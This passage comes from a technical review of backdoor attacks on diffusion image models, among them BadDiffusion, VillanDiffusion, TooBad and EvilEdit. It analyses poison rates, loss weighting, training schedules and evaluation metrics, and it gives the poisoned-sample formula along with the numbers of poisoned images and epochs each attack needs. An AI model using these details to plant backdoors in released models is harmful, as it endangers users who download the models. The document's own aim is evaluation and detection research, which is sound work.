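- Backdoored models that they fine-tuned from a pre-trained model reached 8.22 after 30 epochs and 6.40 after 100, at a 10 per cent poison rate. Li and colleagues point out that this beats the clean model. But the clean score is again 12.80, and they give no figure for a clean model that started from the same pre-trained model and had the same fine-tuning.
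- A backdoored model sampled with DPM-Solver scored 9.50. The clean score next to it is still 12.80, which suggests that they did not generate new clean images with DPM-Solver. The improvement may come from the sampler.

At a 50 per cent poison rate, the fine-tuned model scored 6.20 after 100 epochs, while the model trained from scratch scored 18.31. In these experiments, the starting model and training schedule thus affected the score much more than adding a backdoor did.

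### Rare target images in a good batch

A good FID does not rule out false activations. Suppose that a share q of the untriggered images are the target and that the rest match the real images perfectly. Consider a single feature for which the target lies at a distance D from the average of the real images, and let σ be the standard deviation of the real images. The average then moves by q · D, and the contribution to FID is

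(q · D)² + (√((1 − q)σ² + q(1 − q)D²) − σ)²

With invented values of D = 10 and σ = 3, and ignoring the other features, this gives:

| Untriggered target rate | Addition to FID |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003 |
| 1% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.67 |
| 95% | 91 |

FID would expose a model that almost always produces the target, but not one that produces it in 1 per cent of images. A rate of 5 per cent raises FID by about as much as the difference between Li and colleagues' two similar models. The exact increase depends on the features. If the real images vary less, with σ = 0.5, a rate of 5 per cent adds about 3.3 points and 1 per cent adds 0.4.

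Even a 3.3-point worsening in FID could go unnoticed after fine-tuning. In BadDiffusion's first set of figures, 50 epochs of clean training improved FID by about 6 points. A backdoored model could gain that much from training, lose about half of it because one ordinary image in 20 is a hat, and still score better than the model it started from. Clean accuracy, which measures how often ordinary images show what the prompt asked for, is also an average, so one unwanted target image in 100 lowers it by at most one percentage point.

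BadDiffusion's FID rose to 79.27 at a 90 per cent poison rate, with the grey box as trigger and the corner pattern as target. Chou and colleagues attribute such increases to overfitting on the target. FID alone cannot show whether the corner pattern appeared in untriggered images or the model generated worse images of frogs and trucks.

Testers can easily count false activations directly, because they have already generated thousands of untriggered images to calculate FID. If the target is a fixed image, they can apply the same MSE threshold to these images as to the triggered ones. A false activation rate of 1 per cent would give about 100 target images in a sample of 10,000. If none of the 10,000 images matches the target, the true rate for that model and sampler is below 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

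## What the poison rate counts

The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, and it is the usual measure of how much altered data an attack needs. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 5 per cent means 2,500 altered images and 0.5 per cent means 250. A lower rate suggests an easier attack, but only when the attackers have the same powers. Some can change only the data, while others write the training program or edit the finished model. The same rate can also mean very different numbers of altered examples, because datasets vary a lot in size.

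### The dataset behind the percentage

For BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues poison 2,500 randomly selected CIFAR-10 images, or 5 per cent of the dataset, and keep the other 47,500 clean. The poisoned examples all share one trigger and one target, such as an image of a hat, and only the photographs under the trigger differ. The model learns a single association from all of them, so the count overstates how much material the attacker had to prepare.

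The poison rate is normally a share of the fine-tuning set, not of the data on which the model was first trained. The difference hardly matters for CIFAR-10, because Google's clean model had already learned from the same images. It matters a great deal for Stable Diffusion, whose original training set was vastly larger than the sets backdoor researchers use for fine-tuning. In their benchmark, Lin and colleagues ran BadT2I with 500 training examples and took their training data from a sample of 40,000 captioned images. Five hundred is 1.25 per cent of that sample, but it would be 0.00005 per cent of a billion-pair original training set. Poisoning 5 per cent of a set that size would take 50 million pairs.

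### Counting by loss weight

In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues express the poison rate through the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Each image i has a clean weight cᵢ and a backdoor weight bᵢ, both either 0 or 1, and contributes

loss = cᵢ · (clean loss) + bᵢ · (backdoor loss)

With N images in the training set, the poison rate is

(1/N) · Σᵢ bᵢ

The definition leaves the clean weights out, so the same rate can describe different training sets.

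| Clean weight | Backdoor weight | Role of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ordinary training only |
| 0 | 1 | backdoor training only, as in BadDiffusion |
| 1 | 1 | both |

If every image has a backdoor weight of 1, the poison rate is 100 per cent, whatever the clean weights are. The model then never trains on an ordinary image if the clean weights are all 0, but ordinary images make up half of the training if they are all 1. Chou and colleagues set the clean weights to 1 for their text-to-image backdoors, which probably explains why Lin and colleagues list a poison rate of 100 per cent for the text-to-image version of VillanDiffusion and 10 per cent for the unconditional one. Measured as a share of the total loss weight, the figures would be 50 and 10 per cent.

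An attacker can also add poisoned examples without removing any clean ones. Altering 45,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives a poison rate of 90 per cent and leaves 5,000 clean. Adding 45,000 poisoned examples to the original 50,000 gives a rate of 47 per cent. BadDiffusion's threat model allows additions, although its published algorithm converts existing images. A paper that reports "90 per cent" should therefore specify whether the poisoned examples replaced clean images or were added to them.

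An attacker who controls the loss could also use weights other than 0 and 1, which the attack scenario allows even though the definition does not. Giving 250 examples a backdoor weight of 10 would have roughly the same average effect on training as giving 2,500 examples a weight of 1. For this attacker, the poison rate is a training setting they can change at will.

### Contributors, trainers and editors

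Papers often put attacks on one scale of poison rates even though the attackers have different kinds of access.

| Attacker | What the attacker changes | Examples | What a 5 per cent rate would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | pictures or captions in a dataset that someone else uses | BiBadDiff | the attacker altered one in twenty of another person's examples |
| Trainer | the data and the training program | BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion, TooBad | the attacker chose this mixture |
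| Editor | the parameters of a finished model | EvilEdit | nothing, because the attack has no training set |

BiBadDiff works much like BadNets. According to Lin and colleagues, it gives some training images the wrong caption, in the form "A photo of a" plus the target class, and doesn't change the training procedure. They also cite a 2024 paper by Haonan Wang and colleagues on using poisoned data to make a generator reproduce copyrighted material, an attack that, according to the paper's title, works without changes to the fine-tuning pipeline. EvilEdit, by contrast, uses no training data and took about 17 seconds in Lin and colleagues' test.

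A trainer's success at 5 per cent reveals little about what a contributor could do, especially when the trigger is in the starting noise. Ordinary training mixes each image with noise. For a poisoned example, BadDiffusion uses a different mixture:

x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ · y + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · r + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here y is the target, r is the photograph with the trigger on it, and ε is pure noise. The attacker also changes the noise estimate that the network has to learn. Contributors can't make either change, because they control only the files in the dataset, and the victim's program would treat each file as an ordinary training image. If 2,500 of the files were hats, the model would learn to draw a hat from ordinary noise about one time in twenty. Photographs with grey boxes would similarly teach it to draw photographs with grey boxes. Neither result would be a backdoor, even at a higher poison rate.

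Triggers in captions differ from triggers in the noise because VillanDiffusion's text version trains on its poisoned pairs with the ordinary loss for captioned images. A contributor could therefore supply such pairs and let the victim's training program implant the backdoor. Chou and colleagues write that traditional data poisoning does not work with diffusion models, but their formula suggests that this applies more to triggers in the noise than to triggers in captions. Their experiment still isn't evidence that a contributor could succeed in practice, because it used one poisoned pair for every clean pair, and few people could supply half of someone else's dataset.

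A trainer has other advantages over a contributor. BadDiffusion's attacker can check the model before releasing it, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. A contributor doesn't normally know the victim's training settings and may get only one attempt. The victim may also clean the data, such as by removing duplicate images, which would reduce 2,500 copies of the same hat to one.

Truong and Le argue that low poison rates matter because attackers can usually alter only a small part of the training data. This is true of people who contribute data, but TooBad's attacker fine-tunes the model and publishes it, and could poison half of the data as easily as half a per cent. Truong and Le also mention insiders and companies that fine-tune models for others. A low rate would help an insider who could change the training program but only a few of the images, though that combination seems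 unusual. For other attackers who train the model, the main benefit of a low rate is probably that it does less damage to ordinary images.

TooBad also requires work that the poison rate doesn't include. Before fine-tuning, the attacker searches for a suitable trigger using the clean model, or a similar one if the clean model is unavailable. On CIFAR-10, the search takes about 5 minutes, compared with roughly 2 hours for fine-tuning, and uses no training images. But a data contributor may not have access to either model.

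### From 5 to 20 per cent

BadDiffusion's results show how quickly success can change with the poison rate. The next table covers all ten combinations of trigger and target that Chou and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. The success rates are calculated from the average MSEs, again assuming that every image is either an exact copy or a complete miss.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Implied success rate, worst to best combination |
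|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 32% to 70% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 94% to 99% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 99% to almost 100% |

At a poison rate of 5 per cent, which Chou and colleagues considered sufficient in most settings, the backdoor exists but is unreliable. Their later estimate for VillanDiffusion, about 10 per cent, fits the table better. Truong and Le's re-runs of VillanDiffusion, in which success rose steeply between 5 and 10 per cent, also fit it better.

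On CelebA-HQ, Chou and colleagues considered a poison rate of 20 per cent, or 6,000 of the 30,000 images, enough for both attacks. For BadDiffusion with eyeglasses as the trigger and the cat as the target, the implied success rate at 20 per cent is 99 per cent. The grey box trigger with the hat target gives only 74 per cent at that poison rate and needs 30 per cent to reach 99. The figures for faces include no poison rate between 0 and 20 per cent, so fewer images might have been enough for the cat.

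Score-based models seem to need far more poisoning. Lin and colleagues ran VillanDiffusion on one at a poison rate of 98 per cent. If the poisoned images replaced clean ones, only 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images were left. The FID was 87.48, compared with 13.50 for VillanDiffusion on a DDPM at 10 per cent, and the triggered images were also further from the target. A claim that a given poison rate "is enough" therefore needs to include the type of model as well as the dataset.

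### Success with a hundred poisoned images

TooBad works at much lower poison rates. The table shows Truong and Le's success rates for their own attack on CIFAR-10, with a dash where their tables give no figure.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Hat | Cat | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 68% | 66% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 250 | — | 83% | 81% |
| 1% | 500 | 93% | 87% | 86% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 94% | 92% | 93% |
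| 3% | 1,500 | 93% | — | — |
| 5% | 2,500 | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

According to the abstract, success rates exceed 85 per cent at a poison rate of 0.5 per cent. The cat and the stop sign fall slightly short of this, so the figure presumably refers to the hat. Increasing the number of poisoned images from 100 to 250 halves the cat's failure rate, from 34 to 17 per cent, and increasing it to 1,000 roughly halves the failure rate again. The hat's success rate barely changes between poison rates of 1 and 3 per cent. The small dip at 3 per cent is probably random variation, since each figure is an average of only three runs.

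The comparison with BadDiffusion is fairer than most comparisons between papers because both attacks fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model for 50 epochs, with the same learning rate and batch size, and both used a hat as a target. BadDiffusion's implied success rate for the hat passes 90 per cent between poison rates of 5 and 10 per cent, while TooBad's passes it between 0.2 and 1 per cent. TooBad therefore needs between 5 and 50 times fewer poisoned images to reach that level, which agrees with Truong and Le's claim of an order of magnitude. The main uncertainty is that Truong and Le's criterion for a match may be looser or stricter than an exact copy.

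On CelebA-HQ, Truong and Le attacked a latent diffusion model, which generates a compressed version of the image and then expands it. TooBad succeeded 98 per cent of the time at a poison rate of 5 per cent, or 1,500 images if they used the whole dataset. They tested only poison rates of 5 and 10 per cent on this dataset, so it is unclear whether TooBad's results at rates below 1 per cent also hold for faces.

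### Why one rate is not enough

Lin and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 at five poison rates, with the cat as the target. For each attack, the table gives the average MSE of the triggered images, followed by the FID of the ordinary images.

| Poison rate | BadDiffusion | VillanDiffusion | TrojDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 / 18.21 | 0.03 / 13.50 | 0.07 / 19.71 |
| 30% | 0.000026 / 18.46 | 0.000016 / 13.18 | 0.07 / 19.81 |
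| 50% | 0.0000045 / 19.27 | 0.0000029 / 14.43 | 0.07 / 19.68 |
| 70% | 0.0000031 / 20.95 | 0.0000021 / 15.80 | 0.07 / 19.82 |
| 90% | 0.0000025 / 26.54 | 0.0000020 / 21.36 | 0.07 / 19.28 |

For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, nearly all the useful improvement comes between poison rates of 10 and 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, BadDiffusion's typical error is only about one brightness step out of 255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Beyond that, more poisoning can't visibly improve the target, but it does make ordinary images worse.

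The ranking also depends on the rate. BadDiffusion has the lower MSE at 10 per cent, and VillanDiffusion does at the other four rates. Lin and colleagues say that VillanDiffusion performs better. This is true from 30 per cent upwards, but at those rates both attacks reproduce the cat almost exactly, so the difference does not matter in practice. Their main comparison uses 10 per cent, where the curve is steep and a slightly different rate could have changed the result.

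TrojDiff is the clearest example of what testing at only one poison rate can miss. Its MSE is about three times BadDiffusion's at 10 per cent, but more than 2,000 times BadDiffusion's at 30 per cent. Something other than a shortage of poisoned examples limits TrojDiff in this test.

Lin and colleagues suggest that TrojDiff is stable because it adds poisoned data and leaves the existing data unchanged. This could explain the FID, since the model trains on all the clean images at every rate. It doesn't explain why the MSE stays at 0.07 while the amount of poisoned data presumably grows ninefold. The attack may consistently produce an image that differs slightly from the target, or the poison-rate setting may have had no effect for TrojDiff. Inspecting individual images, or adding a run at a poison rate of 0 per cent, would help distinguish these explanations.

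The test also starts at too high a poison rate to show where BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion begin to work. Rates of 1, 2 and 5 per cent would have been more informative than 50, 70 and 90. A full curve lets readers find the lowest rate at which an attack reaches, say, 90 per cent success, and see how much image quality suffers at that rate. That is a better basis for comparing two attacks than their success at a single rate, which may be too low for either to work or high enough for both to succeed every time.

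### From 0 to 51,200 in one column

Lin and colleagues also measure an attack's efficiency by its "data usage", which they define as the amount of poisoned data required, together with the poisoning ratio. They report it in several units, and lower values count as better.

| Attack | Target | Data usage | What the figure appears to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion | fixed image | 10% | share of training images |
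| VillanDiffusion, text version | fixed image | 100% | share of captioned images with a backdoor loss |
| RickRolling | dog to cat | 25,600 | prompts processed during training |
| RickRolling | black and white | 51,200 | prompts processed during training |
| BiBadDiff | patch | 850 | captioned images with a false label |
| BadT2I | patch, dog to cat, or black and white | 500 | different captioned images |
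| PaaS | dog to cat | 6 | example pictures |
| EvilEdit | dog to cat | 0 | no training data |

RickRolling's figures, which are far larger than BadT2I's 500, probably include repeated uses of the same prompts. The 51,200 is larger than Lin and colleagues' training sample of 40,000 pairs, so if the prompts came from that sample, some must have been used more than once. Their settings for the dog-to-cat attack list 32 poisoned prompts per step for 100 steps, or 3,200 in total, and the reported 25,600 is exactly eight times that. The settings don't explain the factor of eight, but a figure that is a multiple of the number of steps suggests a count of uses.

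BadT2I also reused its 500 examples many times during training. Its dog-to-cat attack ran for 8,000 steps, which comes to 32,000 examples, counting repeats, if each step processed four, as the settings suggest. By that count BadT2I used slightly more data than RickRolling, rather than a fiftieth as much. RickRolling also needs fewer resources per example, because it changes only the text encoder and so needs text but presumably no images. In Lin and colleagues' tests, RickRolling took under 5 minutes and BadT2I took almost 4 hours.

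PaaS has one of the smallest counts of poisoned pictures in the benchmark but some of the largest poison rates. Lin and colleagues tested two versions, both with 6 poisoned pictures. One teaches the model a new word, and its poison rate is 100 per cent if those 6 pictures are its entire training set. The other, based on a technique called DreamBooth, also has a setting for 12 ordinary pictures of the same class. With those included, the rate would be a third.

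The column also shows how much data each attack used, which isn't necessarily how much it needed. Lin and colleagues varied the poison rate only for the three attacks in the earlier table, so BadT2I might work just as well with 100 examples, or much better with 5,000. EvilEdit's 0 isn't directly comparable with PaaS's 6, because editing a model's parameters is a different kind of attack from supplying misleading pictures.

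### Reporting counts and shares

VillanDiffusion's text experiments used a poison rate of 100 per cent on both caption datasets, which meant about 750 poisoned pairs for the Pokemon set and 27,000 for the faces. On the two image datasets, different rates gave similar counts. Chou and colleagues considered 10 per cent sufficient for CIFAR-10 and 20 per cent for CelebA-HQ, which correspond to 5,000 and 6,000 images. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the images and the training settings also differed.

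The tests on CIFAR-10 can't show whether the count or the share matters more. They vary the rate in a dataset of fixed size, so both rise together. Three training sets would separate them:

| Training images | Poisoned images | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 5% |

The two sets with 500 poisoned images should give similar success rates if the count matters, while the two sets at 5 per cent should give similar rates if the share matters. The comparison requires training all three models for the same number of steps. For a fixed target, the share seems likely to matter more, because the examples are nearly identical and the share determines how often the model trains on one of them. For a target such as "any cat", the number of different examples may matter more, since the model has to learn from their variety.

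Papers should report the number of poisoned examples and the size of the training set, because readers can't recover the count from a percentage alone. They should also state whether the poisoned examples replaced clean ones or were added to them, and give any loss weights other than 1.

A contributor has reasons to care about both figures. The count determines how much material the contributor has to place in the dataset, and the share determines how easily someone could find it by checking a random sample. If a share p of the examples is poisoned and the inspector recognises every poisoned example, the chance of finding at least one among n is

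1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a poison rate of 5 per cent, checking about 60 random examples gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one. At 0.2 per cent, it takes about 1,500. Only people who can see the training data can make this check. Someone who downloads a finished BadDiffusion or TooBad model can inspect only the model, whether the attacker poisoned 0.2 per cent of the data or 90 per cent.

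## How the training schedule changes the result

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on the number of poisoned examples and on how long and how strongly the model trains on them. In one BadDiffusion experiment with a 5 per cent poison rate, the implied success rate rose from 12 per cent after 10 epochs to 70 per cent after 40. An experimenter who stopped after 10 epochs would have concluded that a 5 per cent poison rate was far too low.

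### Poisoned exposures

In each epoch, the training program works through the dataset in batches and updates the model once per batch. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion and TooBad all used a batch size of 128 images on CIFAR-10, which gives about 391 updates per epoch.

Multiplying the number of poisoned examples by the number of epochs gives the number of *poisoned exposures*, a simple measure that combines the poison rate with the length of training.

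| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Epochs | Poisoned exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 5 | 12,500 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 50 | 12,500 |

The two schedules with 12,500 exposures are still quite different. With 5 per cent of the images poisoned, a typical batch contains about six poisoned images, and training ends after about 2,000 updates. With 0.5 per cent poisoned, about half of the batches contain no poisoned images, and training takes nearly 20,000 updates.

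The count also ignores the learning rate and the batch size. Suppose that a share p of N training examples is poisoned, and that training lasts E epochs with batch size B and learning rate η. There are N · E / B updates, and the poisoned examples contribute a share p of each one on average. With the simplest training method, their total push on the parameters is therefore roughly proportional to

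η · p · (N · E / B) = η · (poisoned exposures) / B

By this estimate, doubling the learning rate has about the same effect as doubling the exposures, and doubling the batch size about the same effect as halving them. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every exposure changes the model by the same amount, and because BadDiffusion used Adam, a training method that rescales each update. Neither of Chou and colleagues' two papers varies the learning rate or batch size alone, so neither directly measures how each affects attack success.

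The number of poisoned images seen in training also doesn't account for forgetting. Updates on clean images can partly undo what the model learned from a poisoned one, and there are 199 clean images for every poisoned image at a poison rate of 0.5 per cent, compared with 19 at 5 per cent. The order matters for the same reason. Five epochs with poisoned data followed by 45 clean epochs give the same count as the reverse order, but would probably leave a weaker backdoor.

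### The same exposures in fewer epochs

Chou and colleagues measured BadDiffusion every 10 epochs at three poison rates, using the grey box as the trigger. The next table gives success rates calculated from their average mean squared errors (MSEs), again assuming that every image is either an exact copy of the target or a complete miss.

| Epochs | Hat, 5% | Hat, 20% | Hat, 50% | Corner, 5% | Corner, 20% | Corner, 50% |
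|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 65% | over 99% | 1% | 28% | 97% |
| 20 | 32% | 97% | over 99% | 19% | 63% | 93% |
| 30 | 41% | over 99% | over 99% | 24% | 95% | over 99% |
| 40 | 70% | over 99% | over 99% | 48% | 99% | over 99% |
| 50 | 70% | over 99% | over 99% | 56% | over 99% | over 99% |

At a 20 per cent poison rate, the hat backdoor still seems to fail about one time in three after 10 epochs, and the average structural similarity (SSIM) is only 0.61. Chou and colleagues conclude that 10 epochs are sufficient in this case, but 20 would be better. The corner pattern needs 30. At a 50 per cent poison rate, 10 epochs are enough for the hat.

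The table also shows that schedules with the same number of poisoned exposures can give different success rates. The model has 100,000 poisoned exposures after 40 epochs at 5 per cent or 10 epochs at 20 per cent. The implied success rates for the hat are 70 per cent with the 40-epoch schedule and 65 per cent with the 10-epoch one, but for the corner pattern they are 48 and 28 per cent. The model reaches 500,000 exposures after 50 epochs at 20 per cent or 20 epochs at 50 per cent. The hat is nearly perfect with both schedules, while the corner pattern succeeds over 99 per cent of the time with 50 epochs and 93 per cent with 20. The longer schedule had the lower MSE in all four comparisons.

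TooBad's results suggest the opposite. Truong and Le report nearly 100 per cent success after 5 epochs at a 5 per cent poison rate, or 12,500 exposures. With the same number of exposures spread over 50 epochs at a 0.5 per cent poison rate, TooBad reached 83 per cent for the cat and 81 per cent for the stop sign. The target in the 5-epoch test was the hat, which reached only 93 per cent even with 25,000 exposures at a 1 per cent poison rate.

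Forgetting could explain the difference, since TooBad's low rates leave long stretches of clean training between poisoned images. BadDiffusion's rates in these comparisons are all at least 5 per cent, so almost every batch contains a poisoned image, and the number of updates may matter more. Part of the difference could also be chance, because BadDiffusion models seem to vary a lot between experiments. Either way, exposures are useful for spotting very unequal schedules, but not for predicting a success rate.

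### Fine-tuning or starting from scratch

The starting point matters because a pre-trained model can already generate ordinary images and only has to learn the backdoor. Chou and colleagues compared 50 epochs of fine-tuning with 400 epochs of training from scratch. They recommend fine-tuning as the more efficient attack and report that it produces better ordinary images and a "comparable" MSE. The table shows the average MSEs of the triggered images.

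| Poison rate | Hat, fine-tuned | Hat, from scratch | Corner, fine-tuned | Corner, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.158 | 0.0000032 | 0.0532 | 0.0000463 |
| 20% | 0.0000119 | 0.0000023 | 0.000148 | 0.0000087 |
| 50% | 0.0000148 | 0.0000023 | 0.0000196 | 0.0000084 |

The description "comparable" is fair at poisoning rates of 20 and 50 per cent, where every model reproduces the target almost exactly. At 5 per cent, the fine-tuned model's MSE on the hat is nearly 50,000 times the other model's. The MSE values imply that the fine-tuned model produces the hat about 34 per cent of the time (70 per cent in the 10-epoch test), while the other model produces it practically always.

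However, training from scratch could have the advantage only because it exposes the model to more poisoned images, not because an untrained model is easier to backdoor. At a 5 per cent poison rate, 400 epochs of training from scratch give a million poisoned exposures, eight times as many as 50 epochs of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also works almost perfectly at a 20 per cent poison rate, which gives 500,000 exposures, and this supports the first explanation. Separating the two explanations would require fine-tuning for 400 epochs or training from scratch for 50. The results from scratch also come from single runs.

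The practical advice still seems sound for an attacker who controls the training data, because raising the poison rate from 5 to 20 per cent takes much less computation than training eight times as long. The low success rate of fine-tuning at 5 per cent seems to result from the short schedule rather than from a minimum poison rate that BadDiffusion requires.

### TooBad's three to five epochs

TooBad's trigger already moves the clean model's output towards the target, so fine-tuning has less left to change. Part of TooBad's advantage may therefore exist before fine-tuning begins, so the success curve should include epoch 0.

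Truong and Le plotted attack success during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at poison rates of 5 and 10 per cent. TooBad came close to 100 per cent within 3 to 5 epochs at both rates, while VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion still failed completely at epoch 5. The two older attacks need more than 30 to 50 epochs to approach the same performance, according to the paper.

After 50 epochs at a 10 per cent poisoning rate, VillanDiffusion reached a success rate of 96 per cent and UIBDiffusion reached 74 per cent. At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, they reached only 38 and 16 per cent. Only VillanDiffusion at the higher rate got close to TooBad within the experiment. If it caught up between epochs 30 and 50, it needed between 150,000 and 250,000 poisoned exposures, while TooBad needed 7,500 to 12,500 at the 5 per cent rate.

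VillanDiffusion might also have done better with more training. Chou and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs in their own CIFAR-10 experiments, twice as long as in this comparison, with the same learning rate and batch size. BadDiffusion's gains between 10 and 40 epochs suggest that the extra training could matter at a 5 per cent poison rate. It could narrow the gap in final success rates, but it would not change how quickly TooBad reaches its final rate.

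### Five minutes of preparation

Truong and Le plot attack success against epochs of fine-tuning. They leave out the search for the trigger because they consider the time it takes negligible. Fine-tuning for 50 epochs takes 2 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per epoch, while the search takes 5 minutes. The next table is based on the assumption that an epoch takes the same time for both attacks.

| Schedule | Preparation | Fine-tuning | Total | Preparation as a share |
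|---|---|---|---|---|
| TooBad, 3 epochs | 5 min | 7 min | 12 min | 41% |
| TooBad, 5 epochs | 5 min | 12 min | 17 min | 29% |
| TooBad, 50 epochs | 5 min | 120 min | 125 min | 4% |
| VillanDiffusion, 30 epochs | none | 72 min | 72 min | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, 50 epochs | none | 120 min | 120 min | 0% |

Preparation takes about as long as two epochs of training, which is negligible next to 50 epochs but not next to the 3 to 5 that TooBad is supposed to need. A fair plot would therefore shift TooBad's curve about two epochs to the right. TooBad would still be far ahead, with a total time of 12 to 17 minutes compared with 72 to 120 minutes for VillanDiffusion.

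UIBDiffusion's curve also leaves out preparation time. Its trigger comes from a separate search that uses an image classifier, whereas VillanDiffusion's stop-sign trigger needs no search. A plot against total time would have to include the search time for both attacks that need one.

A model that reproduces the hat after five epochs may not yet produce ordinary images well enough to be released. With BadDiffusion, ordinary images were worse after 10 epochs than before fine-tuning and improved only later. Truong and Le do not give a separate training length for their comparison of the attacks' image quality, but their general setting is 50 epochs. If they used 50 epochs for that comparison, the fast success and the good ordinary images come from different points in training. Fréchet inception distance (FID) scores for the five-epoch models would show whether an attacker could stop that early.

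### Four schedules for the same faces

Attacks tested on CelebA-HQ are hard to compare because their training schedules differ. The table lists the main tests on this dataset, on the assumption that each used all 30,000 images and that Truong and Le used their general setting of 50 epochs for the latent diffusion models they tested. Results marked "implied" come from average MSEs.

| Attack | Model | Epochs | Poison rate | Poisoned exposures | Success |
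|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM | 100 | 20% | 600,000 | 99% for the cat (implied) |
| VillanDiffusion | DDPM | 1,500 | 20% | 9 million | 97% or more with most samplers (implied) |
| VillanDiffusion | latent | 2,000 | 50% | 30 million | practically none |
| VillanDiffusion, re-run for TooBad | latent | 50 | 10% | 150,000 | 76% |
| TooBad | latent | 50 | 5% | 75,000 | 98% |

A 20 per cent poison rate was enough for both BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion on a DDPM, but VillanDiffusion trained for 15 times as many epochs, with batches of 16 images instead of 64. It therefore used about 2.8 million updates, 60 times BadDiffusion's 47,000. Chou and colleagues give no results for a shorter VillanDiffusion run, so it may work with fewer updates.

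Whether a 20 per cent poison rate is enough for VillanDiffusion also depends on the sampler. With the cat as the target, the MSE at that rate is 0.0033 with one version of DPM-Solver and 0.335 with another, compared with 0.385 for the clean model. With the hat as the target, UniPC fails, although it worked for the cat. These exceptions are hard to interpret because the cat results table also contains suspicious repetitions. At 20 per cent, five of the nine sampler settings have identical FID, MSE and SSIM to every printed digit, and two others are identical to each other. Different samplers should produce at least slightly different images, so some figures may come from reused images or copied entries.

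The results for latent diffusion models conflict more seriously. Chou and colleagues trained a latent model with VillanDiffusion for 2,000 epochs. With the stop sign as trigger and the hat as target, the MSE was 0.251 at poison rates of 30 and 50 per cent, the same as the clean model's. The attack started working at 70 per cent. With the eyeglasses as trigger and the cat as target, it worked only at 90 per cent. When Truong and Le ran VillanDiffusion on a latent model, it succeeded 32 per cent of the time at a 5 per cent poison rate and 76 per cent at 10 per cent.

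The schedule makes this conflict harder to explain. If the re-run lasted 50 epochs, it had one two-hundredth as many exposures as the original experiment at 50 per cent, which produced no effect. TooBad's general settings use the same learning rate as the original, 0.0002, but batches eight times as large. Something other than training length must have differed. The sampler is one candidate, since the original test used deterministic samplers, while TooBad's general setting is a stochastic one with 1,000 steps. The two groups may also have applied the trigger to the compressed image differently. Releasing both training programs and trying each model with both kinds of sampler would help find the cause.

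Lin and colleagues' benchmark used 50 epochs and a 50 per cent poison rate on CelebA-HQ and obtained poor results. This schedule gives 750,000 poisoned exposures, more than the 600,000 in BadDiffusion's successful test at 20 per cent. But it had half as many epochs, which may have been too few for the model to recover its ordinary image quality and learn the target reliably, or the benchmark's code or other settings may have been less suitable. The poor results therefore don't show that the original attacks fail on faces, and 600,000 exposures can't be treated as a general requirement.

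These tests do not support a ranking of the attacks on CelebA-HQ, because they differ in the type of model, the trigger and target, the sampler, the number of runs and the measure of success, as well as the training schedule. The fairest comparison is within TooBad's own experiment. At a 5 per cent poison rate on the latent model, TooBad succeeded 98 per cent of the time, VillanDiffusion 32 per cent and UIBDiffusion 19 per cent, apparently under the same schedule. This supports TooBad's lead in that setting, but the size of the lead is uncertain because of the unexplained conflict in VillanDiffusion's results.

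### When to stop training

Experimenters comparing attacks can train each one for the same number of epochs, with the same amount of computation, or until it stops improving. The choice can change the result, because some attacks need more training than others.

Training for equal epochs, or the same number of passes over the data, is easy to arrange. It works well for comparing two versions of an attack on one dataset, but it ignores preparation and favours attacks that learn quickly. Equal epochs also mean little across datasets of different sizes. For the text-to-image version of VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps with one caption per step, which is about 67 passes over the 750 Pokemon training captions but fewer than two over the 27,000 face captions. Every step included the backdoor part of the training objective, so each model had 50,000 poisoned exposures.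 With equal epochs, the face model would have had 36 times as many exposures as the Pokemon model.

Giving each attack the same amount of computation shows which one achieves more with it. For example, 17 minutes on the hardware used for TooBad would be enough for its preparation and five epochs, or for seven epochs of VillanDiffusion. TooBad would almost certainly do better, because VillanDiffusion was still failing completely at epoch 5. The time counted should include preparation and any failed attempts, and every attack has to run on the same hardware. A short comparison doesn't show how well a slower attack would eventually work.

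Training to convergence, or until further training brings no meaningful improvement, is better for comparing what attacks can eventually achieve. But experimenters have to state which measurement must stop improving and for how long. Chou and colleagues write that they trained both the fine-tuned models and those trained from scratch to convergence. Yet when they measured every 10 epochs at a 5 per cent poison rate, the corner pattern's MSE still fell by 17 per cent between epochs 40 and 50. The hat's MSE had levelled off over the same period, so the decision about when to stop would have depended on the target.

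Attack success and image quality can converge at different times. With half of the images poisoned, BadDiffusion produced the target image, a hat, almost perfectly after 10 epochs, but its FID continued to improve from 18.93 to 10.82 by epoch 50. Stopping training based on attack success alone would have left ordinary images poor. If FID is the only criterion, training might stop before a slow attack's backdoor works.

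Papers that make claims about speed could report the total time each attack needs to reach a stated goal, such as 90 per cent success with an FID no worse than that of an equally trained clean model. An attack that doesn't reach the goal within the longest run would count as unfinished at that point. Publishing the success rate and FID every few epochs would let readers apply a different goal without retraining the models.

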